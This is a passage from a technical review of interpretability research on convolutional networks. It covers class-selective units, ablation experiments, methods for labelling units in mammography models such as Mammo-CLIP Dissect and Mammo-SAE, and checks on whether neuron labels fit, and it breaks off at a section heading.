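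Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity does not predict damage to overall accuracy. They disagreed with Morcos and colleagues about single classes, finding that removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review that shares two authors with the original criticism, put this correlation at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. The sign is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change. The square of this correlation is the share of variation explained, so the ranking by selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranking by damage. Many highly selective units were not critical for a class, although some were.

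Knowing what a unit responds to is more useful for predicting which class will be harmed most by removing it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict the scene class most harmed by each ablation, then tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38.1% of units when it used their selectivity for each class, and 38.7% when it used their overlap with labelled concepts, as in Network Dissection. Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right 0.3% of the time, though a fairer baseline would always guess the class that is most often harmed the most.

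The size of the losses remained in dispute. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the evidence unconvincing, citing an average loss of around 8% in class performance and 50% in one extreme case. The paper also predicts, without testing it, that removing all 37 aeroplane units from a ResNet would barely affect its ability to detect aeroplanes. But in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023), ablating one unit that responded to mashed avocado lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on "guacamole" by 84%. That unit was a chosen example, so the result doesn't show how common such large losses are.

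The pattern also appears in audio. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes a model in which 26 units responded specifically to both classical music and jazz. Switching them off affected genre classification more than switching off random units did.

### Removing small groups of units

Bau and colleagues had already removed groups of units in their 2020 study of VGG-16, the scene classifier with the aeroplane unit described earlier. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone harmed performance on that class. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

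The team then removed groups of units without retraining the network. They measured how well it could tell ski resorts from other scenes, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy, and how well it classified scenes across all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski resorts | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
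| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognises about 7%. Removing 20 of the 512 units therefore caused the network to miss nearly all ski resorts, most of which it had recognised before, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

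Results for the other classes were similar. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so the method did not simply pick units that happened to look important on the test images.

The researchers chose units by how much removing them hurt the network's performance, and only afterwards looked up what those units respond to. This limits what the experiment proves about concepts, though it does show that a few units carry most of the information for a class. To test the label "snow" itself, one would remove all units that match it and check whether performance drops more on snowy scenes than on others.

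The same study came closer to such a test with a network trained to generate pictures of outdoor scenes with churches. Bau and colleagues selected units by the objects they matched. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors only in plausible places, such as the position of a window, and not in the sky. These units clearly affect the objects they are labelled with, but the result also depends on what the rest of the network computes from the surroundings. A unit's effect on the output is harder to see in a classifier, because the output is only a list of class scores.

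### Redundancy and cumulative ablation

If two units carry the same information, removing either one may not change the network's classification. Suppose a network classifies a patch as cancer when its score is above zero. The bias is −3, and two calcification units each add 4, so the score is 5. Without one of them, the score is 1, and the network still classifies the patch as cancer. Without both, the score is −3, and the network misses the cancer. A researcher who ablated the units one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them to detect the cancer.

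The opposite problem occurs when units are informative only together. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of two units that are each either on or off. The image belongs to one class if exactly one unit is on, and to the other class otherwise. The two units together determine the class, but neither is informative alone, so a ranking of single units by selectivity would put both at the bottom.

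Because of redundancy, Amjad and colleagues preferred cumulative ablation, which means removing more and more units in a fixed order and tracking the fall in accuracy. They trained fully connected networks on three collections of small images and ranked the units by three measures from information theory: entropy (which reflects how much a unit's activation varies between images), the mutual information defined above, and a version of class selectivity.

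In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, which switches off random units during training, removing the least informative units first did far more damage than removing units at random. This seemed to support Morcos and colleagues, but the team had ranked all units of a network together, and the least informative ones were almost all in the first layer. These first-layer units responded to general features that the second layer combined into more class-specific ones, so removing them deprived the later units of their input.

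Ranking the units within each layer reversed the result. In networks with rectifiers, removing the most informative or selective units generally did more damage than removing random ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes losses of 4 and 6 points, while two in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer of this invented example, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units, high selectivity goes with low damage.

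Cumulative ablation also showed the redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the team had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third layer, only about 70 units were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

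The paradox cannot fully explain the original finding, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlations for each layer separately and found none in the later layers. Batch normalisation may account for some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues generally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in the networks they trained with it. Morcos and colleagues also observed that batch normalisation lowers the selectivity of units and makes networks more robust to ablation. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that it reduces how much ablating one unit can harm accuracy on a single class. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation too, so ablating one of *DeepMiner*'s calcification units might have little effect even if the network makes good use of calcifications.

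The size of a unit's weights may be a better guide to its importance than its selectivity. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a filter's absolute weights correlated with the damage from removing it, both overall and in the worst-hit class. Methods for shrinking networks often rely on this relationship to choose what to delete. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests a similar assumption for individual weights by ranking every weight in a network and removing different parts of the ranking. Ranking units by weight might identify some worth studying, but it doesn't show what they respond to.

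### Training networks to have less selective units

Ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether networks need such units to perform well. Suppose two mammogram classifiers have the same AUC, but one represents calcifications in a single unit and the other represents them across fifty. Ablating the single unit might ruin the first network's performance on calcified cancers, which would show that this network relies on it. The second network would still show that good performance does not require a calcification unit.

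Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead of the finished network. They added the selectivity index to the loss:

loss = classification error − α · mean selectivity

They averaged the index over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers would not dominate the average. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by making the units respond more evenly to the classes.

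Most of their experiments used a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also trained a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and repeated each setting 20 times.

| Network | Mean selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5 | none |
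| ResNet20 | about 20 | about −2% |
| VGG-16 type | 5 | −0.5% |
| VGG-16 type | 10 | about −1% |

The best ResNet18 had an accuracy of 53.60%, compared with 51.57% after ordinary training, and its mean selectivity had dropped from 0.35 to 0.22. Accuracy declined only when selectivity fell to about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well, and that it can hinder classification.

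A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to directions, much as a rotation hides nameable units. To test this, the team compared the penalised networks with ordinary ones using a measure that ignores rotations, and found that the representations differed by more than a rotation. They also searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity along directions.

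In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity that a combination of units could reach stayed much the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect there because these layers are close to the output. The experiment leaves open the possibility that class information in these layers merely moved from individual units to combinations of units. Wu and colleagues looked for calcification units in this part of the network.

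The experiment does not undermine the ablation results. A network trained without a penalty may still depend on its selective units, even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without them. A hospital that uses a particular classifier needs to know how that classifier works. The experiment bears more on the claim that a network must form concept units to succeed.

### The first epoch of training

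If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces so many. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. They divided the convolutional layers into four successive groups, called modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

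The team ablated units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first three groups of layers, this did more damage early in training than later, although the trend was less clear in one group. Removing units in random order still did more damage in these groups at every stage. In the last group, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training. The original criticism therefore seems to hold for early and intermediate layers, but not for those nearest the output.

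To test whether the early rise matters, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three groups with α = −20, a far stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos had found networks could tolerate. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate, while those penalised only from the fifth epoch did almost as well as networks without a penalty. Further tests narrowed the critical period to the first epoch. When the team removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs. Rewarding selectivity during the early period did not help.

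These results qualify the claim that class selectivity is unnecessary. Networks seem to need it briefly during training, and the selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network may be left over from that period. Why networks need it is less certain. Early in training, the representations of early and late layers were unusually similar, and the team speculates that all layers are learning crude shortcuts to the classes together at that stage. They tested only ResNets on ImageNet.

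The mammogram networks had already passed through this stage while training on photographs, before they were trained on mammograms. It is unclear whether fine-tuning on a new task causes a second rise in selectivity. Recording the selectivity index after each of the five epochs of Wu and colleagues' ResNet-152 fine-tuning could test this.

### Classes and calcifications

All the experiments with the selectivity index concern selectivity for classes, and "calcification" was not a class in either mammogram study. A perfect detector of calcifications can therefore have a low index. Suppose a unit activates at 10 on every patch with calcifications and at 0 on every other patch. If 30% of cancerous patches and 20% of the rest contain calcifications (again invented figures), its class means are 3 and 2, and its selectivity is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.2. Conversely, a unit that responds to a mark on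 the film could have an index close to 1 if only cancerous films carry the mark.

Morcos and colleagues state that they did not measure selectivity for features (particular properties of an image) and that their results may not extend to feature selectivity. They add that a class is a very abstract feature, which would be a reason to expect similar results. But Bau and colleagues found that the units which best match a nameable concept tend to be important for many classes. A unit that detects trees can help to recognise ski resorts, forests and parks, and being useful for several classes may lower its class selectivity. Some of the unselective but important units in the ablation experiments could therefore have been concept detectors.

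Leavitt and Morcos cite some direct evidence on units selective for orientation, such as those that respond to edges at one angle. In an experiment by Ukita, ablating these units harmed classification more than ablating units with little preference for any angle. Edges are much simpler than calcifications, though, and the result concerns convolutional layers near the input.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that finding a feature-selective unit proves little, and that researchers who make a claim about one should predict what happens when it is removed. If a network needs curve units, ablating one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for units that are more selective. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many units, removing a direction for curves should lower accuracy more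 than removing any single curve unit.

For calcifications, such a test would have to measure the damage on patches that show them. In a test set of 2,000 patches, for example, 100 might contain cancer and 30 of those might show calcifications. If ablating a unit made the network miss 15 of the 30 and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by 0.75 points and the share of cancers detected by 15 points, but the share of calcified cancers detected would fall by 50 points. With only two or three classes, even the accuracy for one class can greatly understate the loss, as overall accuracy did for the bedrooms.

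A calcification direction can also be removed for comparison. If a is the list of a layer's activations and v is the direction, with length 1, replacing a with a − (a · v)v removes everything along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In earlier layers, this can produce negative activations that the following layers have never received, and these unnatural values could cause some of the damage. In the last layer of a ResNet, each class score falls by the direction's contribution, as it does when a single unit is removed. The same subtraction works for the direction of a latent in a sparse autoencoder.

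Such a test needs controls. If the network relies on the calcification unit, removing it should impair detection of calcified cancers more than removing a unit that responds to masses, or a random direction of similar strength. Changes in the scores matter even when the verdict stays the same, because redundant units can preserve the verdict. They would show, for example, whether the "very suspicious" unit in *DeepMiner*'s missed cancer had raised the malignant score more than the benign one.

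## Does the label fit the unit?

Ablation measures how much a network depends on a unit but doesn't test whether the unit's label is accurate. Whether the label "calcification" fits depends on how the unit responds to all images, with and without calcifications. The 2018 mammogram studies labelled each unit based on the patches that activated it most strongly, and those patches can seem to support a label even when it fits the unit badly.

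Suppose a probe set contains 10,000 patches, and a unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. All the numbers are invented.

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No calcifications | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |

Precision is the share of patches activating the unit that fit the label, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Recall is the share of patches fitting the label that activate the unit, here 60 out of 200, or 30%.

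The unit's top five patches may still all show calcifications. If the strength of its response were unrelated to calcifications once it fired, this would happen about 7% of the time, or for nearly 150 units in a layer of 2,048 such units. It would happen more often if the strongest activations fit the label best, as they did for the curve detectors.

Low precision means something outside the label also activates the unit, perhaps film noise or a surgical clip. Low recall means the label is too broad, for example if the unit responds only to dense clusters. Both figures depend on the threshold, and precision also depends on the mix of images. If the probe set had only 200 patches without calcifications and the unit fired on the same 0.4% of them, precision would rise to almost 99%, while recall would stay at 30%.

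### Object detectors, measured again

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. They ran an AlexNet trained on ImageNet on the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly, and recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. Their measures included:

- precision among the 60 images that most activate a unit, which is close to how Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had identified object detectors in 2014, with a cut-off of 75%
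- the class selectivity index from the ablation debate
- recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does
- maximum informedness, the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all thresholds and classes, where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold.

Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looked like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 were monarchs, a precision of 98%. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 gave a recall of only 5%, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was lowered to maximise informedness, over 99% of the images that passed were not monarchs, according to Gale and colleagues. The best recall at perfect precision for any unit was 8%.

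The selectivity index could be just as misleading. One unit had an index of 0.94 for a class that made up only 11 of the unit's top 100 images. A unit that is active on only one image would get a perfect index of 1. Some of the units that ablation studies ranked as highly selective may therefore have responded to very few images of their class.

The team also used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses, to test units that Network Dissection had named "bus". The table lists the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks.

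| Network and training | IoU | Buses that activate it | Other images that activate it | Buses in its top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |

On average, all three units were more active for buses than for other images. The VGG-16 unit's mean activation was 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for other images. Yet fewer than half of the images that activated each unit most strongly showed buses. Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. In their view, a unit like 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

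Defenders of object detectors can answer that the false-alarm figure mostly reflects how rare monarchs are. The unit with the highest informedness, another monarch unit, scored 0.91, so at most 9% of the non-monarch images can have exceeded its threshold. There are about 580 non-monarch images for every monarch, so 9% of them would be some 65,000 images, against at most 1,241 monarchs. About 98% of the images above the threshold would then be false alarms, slightly less than the reported figure. If the collection had equal numbers of monarch and non-monarch images, at most 8% of the images above the same unit's threshold would be false alarms.

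The tests were also stricter than the original claims. Network Dissection names a unit for its strongest responses, but the bus table counts any activation above zero. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so responding to a street scene that contains a bus but has another label counts as an error. Several units can share a concept, like the six lamp units in Places-CNN. Each would have low recall for "lamp" even if together they found most lamps.

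Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and that removing selective units tends to harm classification of the matching class most. But neither point justifies a broad name. A unit that fires on 5% of monarch butterfly images may reliably detect something narrower, such as one wing pattern seen from one angle, and should then be named for that.

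### Matching units to 763 phrases

In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to label units in a mammography network. They studied Mammo-CLIP, which has a convolutional image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a mammogram and its report similar. The training data included 13,289 screening examinations from Pittsburgh with their reports, and VinDr-Mammo images with reports generated from the radiologists' findings.

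This model therefore learned from text that mentions calcifications, whereas Wu and colleagues trained their classifiers only on diagnostic labels. A calcification unit is less surprising in this model, and it does not show that such units arise when the training data doesn't mention calcifications.

Salahuddin and colleagues drew up 763 phrases with the help of two radiologists. Of these, 369 concern mammography, including 79 related to calcifications, 73 to masses and 38 to breast density. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, natural things, objects and colours. The team then labelled the units in three steps, adapted from an earlier method called CLIP-Dissect:

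1. Compute an embedding for every probe image and every phrase, and multiply each image's embedding by each phrase's embedding. The result is a table of how well each phrase matches each image.
2. For each unit, record the mean of its feature map on every image.
3. Compare the unit's activations with the column for each phrase, and give the unit the phrase with the highest similarity.

Averaging dilutes the response to a small finding, as it does in *DeepMiner*'s class scores. The mammograms measured 1,520 by 912 pixels, so if each position in the last layer corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, the mean covers about 1,400 positions.

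The similarity measure, SoftWPMI, rewards phrases that fit the unit's most activating images (the top 100 in the main tests) and penalises phrases that fit images in general:

similarity = log p(phrase | top images) − λ log p(phrase)

The team set λ to 1. In a simplified example with invented probabilities, a unit has two top images. "Calcification" fits them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and its overall probability is 0.1, so its similarity is log(0.4 × 0.5) − log 0.1 = 0.69. "Breast" fits both images with a probability of 0.6, but its overall probability is also 0.6, so its similarity is log 0.36 − log 0.6 = −0.51. The unit therefore gets the label "calcification", although "breast" fits each image better.

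The team used the mean similarity over all pairs of units and phrases in a layer as the threshold for deciding which phrases that layer had learned. When they compared two models, they used the higher of the two means. In the mammography-trained model, 298 of the 763 phrases reached the threshold. The 465 that did not included six phrases about architectural distortion, a subtle sign of cancer in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape.

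### Unit 242 and unit 451

For unit 242 in the last layer, the five most similar phrases were "benign skin calcification", "cluster calcification", "benign calcification", "stable calcification" and "secretory calcification". Its top five images from the VinDr-Mammo test set all showed several calcifications.

A radiologist confirmed that the first three phrases described findings in those images, but none of the images showed secretory calcifications. "Stable" means unchanged since an earlier examination, which no single mammogram can show. Salahuddin and colleagues therefore suspect that the match depends more on the keyword "calcification" than on the full phrase. If so, the five phrases amount to one piece of evidence, because phrases that share a word are likely to have similar embeddings and rise in the ranking together.

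The evidence for unit 451, which the team presents as an implant unit, is weaker. The probe set was 84 images from EMBED, a collection from Emory University, and half of them showed breast implants. Four of the unit's top five phrases mentioned implants, and four of its top five images showed them. But five images chosen at random from this set would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time. One of the phrases, "peri-implant fluid", describes something that mammograms cannot show.

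The team also set the number of top images for this test to 84, which was the entire probe set. Only the graded weights that the soft version of the measure gives to images could then distinguish one unit from another.

### What fine-tuning changed

Salahuddin and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder for four tasks: breast density, BI-RADS category, masses and suspicious calcifications. The calcification classifier reached an AUC of 0.975. Mean similarity between units and phrases rose in all the fine-tuned models, but only the calcification classifier matched more phrases for its own task than before fine-tuning, with the gains in the middle and last layers. The mass classifier matched about as many mass phrases as before, and the density classifier matched slightly fewer density phrases.

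In its last layer, seven calcification phrases reached the threshold only after fine-tuning and three only before:

| Only before fine-tuning | Only after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| suture, amorphous, rod-like | dystrophic, skin, secretory, rim-like, eggshell, diffusely scattered punctate, calcifications in a mass |

Training to find suspicious calcifications thus added mostly benign kinds and removed "amorphous", a suspicious shape. This could be useful specialisation, since a classifier must recognise benign deposits to avoid flagging them. The team suggests benign calcifications are easier to see because they can be larger and denser, but also considers that the model may simply have become more sensitive to the keyword.

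The counts exaggerate the change because some of the phrases are synonyms. Radiologists use "secretory" and "rod-like" for the same benign kind of calcification, so the model lost one name for it and gained the other. "Rim-like" and "eggshell" also overlap. A score under which one synonym replaces another probably doesn't measure fine differences in shape.

### A label for every unit

Because the method always picks the most similar phrase, every unit gets a label, even if none of the 763 phrases fits. Network Dissection leaves a unit unnamed when its IoU is too low. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) report in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that only about 20% of units met the criteria of FALCON, an earlier and far more selective labelling method.

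The mean threshold is only a partial safeguard. Unless all similarities in a layer are equal, some will exceed the average, so even a layer of random filters would appear to have learned something. The everyday words serve as a rough control because the probe images were all mammograms. In the published counts, 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%) reached the threshold, compared with 240 of the 369 mammography phrases. A few of the everyday words, such as a colour, may fit, but the 15% rate suggests that many matches above the threshold mean little.

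In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the team used photographs from 20 ImageNet classes as the probe set and took the labels from the general CLIP model, which was trained on everyday images and captions. The network trained on ImageNet matched more mammography phrases than the one trained on mammograms, even though none of the photographs showed a breast X-ray.

Shuffling a unit's activations among the images and repeating the search would provide a baseline. If the best of the 763 phrases often scores as high on the shuffled activations as on the original ones, the original score does not support the label.

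### The same model on both sides

In the main setup, Mammo-CLIP supplies the labels for units in its own image encoder. The encoder computes each image's embedding from its last layer, so unit 242 helps determine which images match "calcification". Some agreement between the unit and the phrase is therefore built in.

If the encoder confuses surgical clips with calcifications, it gives images with clips embeddings close to "calcification", and a unit that responds to clips gets the label "calcification" with a high score. The unit and the label are wrong in the same way, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake. For unit 242, the only independent check was the radiologist's reading of five images.

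The labels have some connection to radiologists' usage, because Mammo-CLIP learned from real reports. Testing how well its phrase scores predict the radiologists' boxes in VinDr-Mammo would measure that connection. The fine-tuned classifiers are only slightly more independent of the labelling model, since they started from its weights.

The shared role also complicates the claim that training on mammograms produces more mammography concepts. For the comparison network, trained on ImageNet, the team used its own image encoder and a text encoder trained on biomedical text. The team mentions no training that aligned the two encoders, so the matches may be close to arbitrary. On mammograms, the comparison network's last layer matched phrases such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". A poor score could come from the labelling model, the network under study, or both.

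### Which scores detect a wrong label

Researchers have used many scores to measure how well a label fits a unit, often without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 of these scores. Each check changes a concept's labels in a way that should lower a useful score. The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad.

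The effect is easiest to see in an invented example where 200 of 10,000 patches are calcified and an ideal calcification unit fires on exactly those 200. The values are calculated from these counts.

| Score | Correct label | Half the labels removed | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
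| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Precision does not fall when the label is too broad, and recall does not fall when it is too narrow. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Accuracy hardly changes, because almost all patches contain no calcifications and do not activate the unit. When the concept is rare, the AUC computed from the unit's activation does not detect a label that is too narrow. IoU and correlation fall clearly in both tests.

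In experiments on vision and language models, five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well each score picked out the correct label for units whose function was known, such as those in a network's output layer, and correlation did best. The WPMI family, which includes Mammo-CLIP Dissect's measure, was borderline and passed only with some settings.

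Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images measures only precision, so the experts' descriptions from 2018 can't rule out a label that is too broad. If every top patch shows pleomorphic calcifications, the label "calcifications" fits them all, even if the unit doesn't respond to other kinds.

### The cost of checking all activations

Measuring correlation is expensive because it also requires judgements on images that activate the unit only weakly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that judging every image for one label would cost about 600 dollars. They cut this to 72 cents by showing raters 90 images per unit, mainly ones that activated the unit and that a vision-language model scored as likely to contain the concept. They weighted the answers to correct for this selection and combined the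 ratings statistically.

The team used this procedure to compare five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet networks. The average correlation between labels and unit activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across the methods, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. The unit with 60% precision and 30% recall has a correlation of 0.42 between its firing and calcifications. Typical automatic labels therefore describe their units less well than "calcifications" describes that imperfect detector, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the study used graded activations and imperfect raters.

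The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. At that error rate, one rater judging all 10,000 patches would correctly mark 174 of the 200 with calcifications and wrongly mark 1,274 of the other 9,800. Oikarinen and colleagues note that specialised fields may need expert raters, so the choice of images matters even more for mammograms.

The number of candidate labels matters as well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as a search for the concept c that best matches a unit. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best one in the list. For AUC,

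r = √( log(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where |C| is the number of candidates, n the number of probe images and ρ the share of images that contain the rarest concept. With 763 phrases, the 4,095 test images of VinDr-Mammo, a concept in 2% of them and δ = 0.05, 2r is about 0.51. The chosen label's AUC could then be half a point below the best available, so the guarantee is almost worthless. The formula does not apply to SoftWPMI, but any search over many phrases and few positive images runs a similar risk. The guarantee also says nothing about whether the best label in the list is a good one.

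Yan and colleagues also test stability by drawing new probe sets at random from the original images and labelling the unit again each time. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, which also produced abstract ones such as "fostering". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using where in the image the unit responds. The same test on unit 242 would need no new annotations.

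### Images that should not activate the unit

A label can also be wrong because two things often occur together. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because many of its top images show cats in cartons. For each top image, they find a similar image on which the unit's activation is below average. If that image shows a cat without a carton, "cat" cannot be what activates the unit. Their method reduces the influence of what the two images share, then chooses a label. They report that this gave more accurate labels, including in a case study on skin cancer.

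For the unit that experts described as "calcification adjacent to masses", the contrasting images would show either a mass without calcifications or calcifications without a mass. Finding such pairs automatically requires an image model that can recognise small deposits, and a general-purpose model may match mammograms mainly by breast shape and density.

Some methods test a label on generated images instead. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that such tests favour labels that are too specific, because images made for other prompts may contain the concept without being labelled with it. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method that depends on generated images, notes that medical imaging may lack good enough generators. Real mammograms with marked findings would be safer test images.

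### Measurements still missing

Neither the 2018 studies nor Mammo-CLIP Dissect reports an individual calcification unit's precision or recall at a stated threshold, its IoU, or its correlation with radiologists' markings over a full range of images. They also don't describe what activates these units moderately. For unit 242, the published evidence is five phrases and five images.

The existing boxes in VinDr-Mammo would be enough to measure unit 242's recall for suspicious calcifications, but not to measure its precision fairly, because benign calcifications have no boxes. To measure precision, a radiologist would have to examine a sample of the images on which the unit fires outside the boxes and sort what it fires on into benign calcifications, other bright objects and noise.

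## Where recent mammography models hold calcification information, and whether they use it

Other experiments on Mammo-CLIP and similar encoders start from the radiological finding, calcification, instead of labelling single units such as unit 242. They measure how well the last layer's activations separate mammograms with and without calcifications, and some then remove part of those activations to see how the output changes. Nearly all of them use weighted combinations of units or the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

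### One fitted direction

Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) tested their *Mammo-CLIP* model on the calcification labels of VinDr-Mammo in three ways. First, they compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of the text prompts "calcification" and "no calcification". Second, they froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its output, which amounts to choosing one direction. Third, they fine-tuned the encoder. They ran all three tests on a version of the model trained only on the Pittsburgh data and on another trained on VinDr-Mammo as well.

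| Readout | AUC, Pittsburgh only | AUC, with VinDr-Mammo |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe, 10% of the labels | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe, all labels | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A single direction in the network, fitted with a tenth of the labels, separates the two groups well. The network had learned from reports that mention calcifications, but it had not been trained to classify them.

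The text prompt does far worse on the same images. Ranking them along the direction between the two phrase embeddings is only a little better than chance. Part of the shortfall may come from VinDr-Mammo's unmarked benign calcifications, since matching such an image to "calcification" counts as an error. The result still weakens the evidence for unit 242's label, which depends on the same kind of match between image and phrase.

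To find out whether a classifier uses the information that a probe can read, someone has to change the activations.

### Keeping and removing latents

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications in VinDr-Mammo, treating each position of the feature maps as a separate example. The autoencoder has 16,384 latents, eight for each of the 2,048 units in Mammo-CLIP's last convolutional layer. The work appeared at a breast-imaging workshop in September 2025, according to Nakka's project page, *MammoSAE* (2025).

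Nakka then used the same autoencoder on the pretrained encoder with a linear classifier on top and on fine-tuned versions, for both calcifications and masses. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 2% in every case. With reconstructed activations, the fine-tuned calcification classifier reached an AUC of 0.979 and the fine-tuned mass classifier 0.855.

To choose latents for a finding, Nakka averaged each latent's activation over all positions of all training images in a class, and ranked the latents by that average. There were two lists for each finding, one for images that have it and one for images that don't. Two interventions followed:

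- Keep the top k latents from each list and set all others to zero.
- Set the top k latents from each list to zero and keep all others.

Because both interventions combine the two lists, k = 10 can involve up to 20 latents. Keeping the top 10 brought the AUC almost back to its original value in several tests. Removing more than 10 caused a sharp drop. Nakka concludes that the model relies on a small set of latents that match the finding.

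### What the ranking selects

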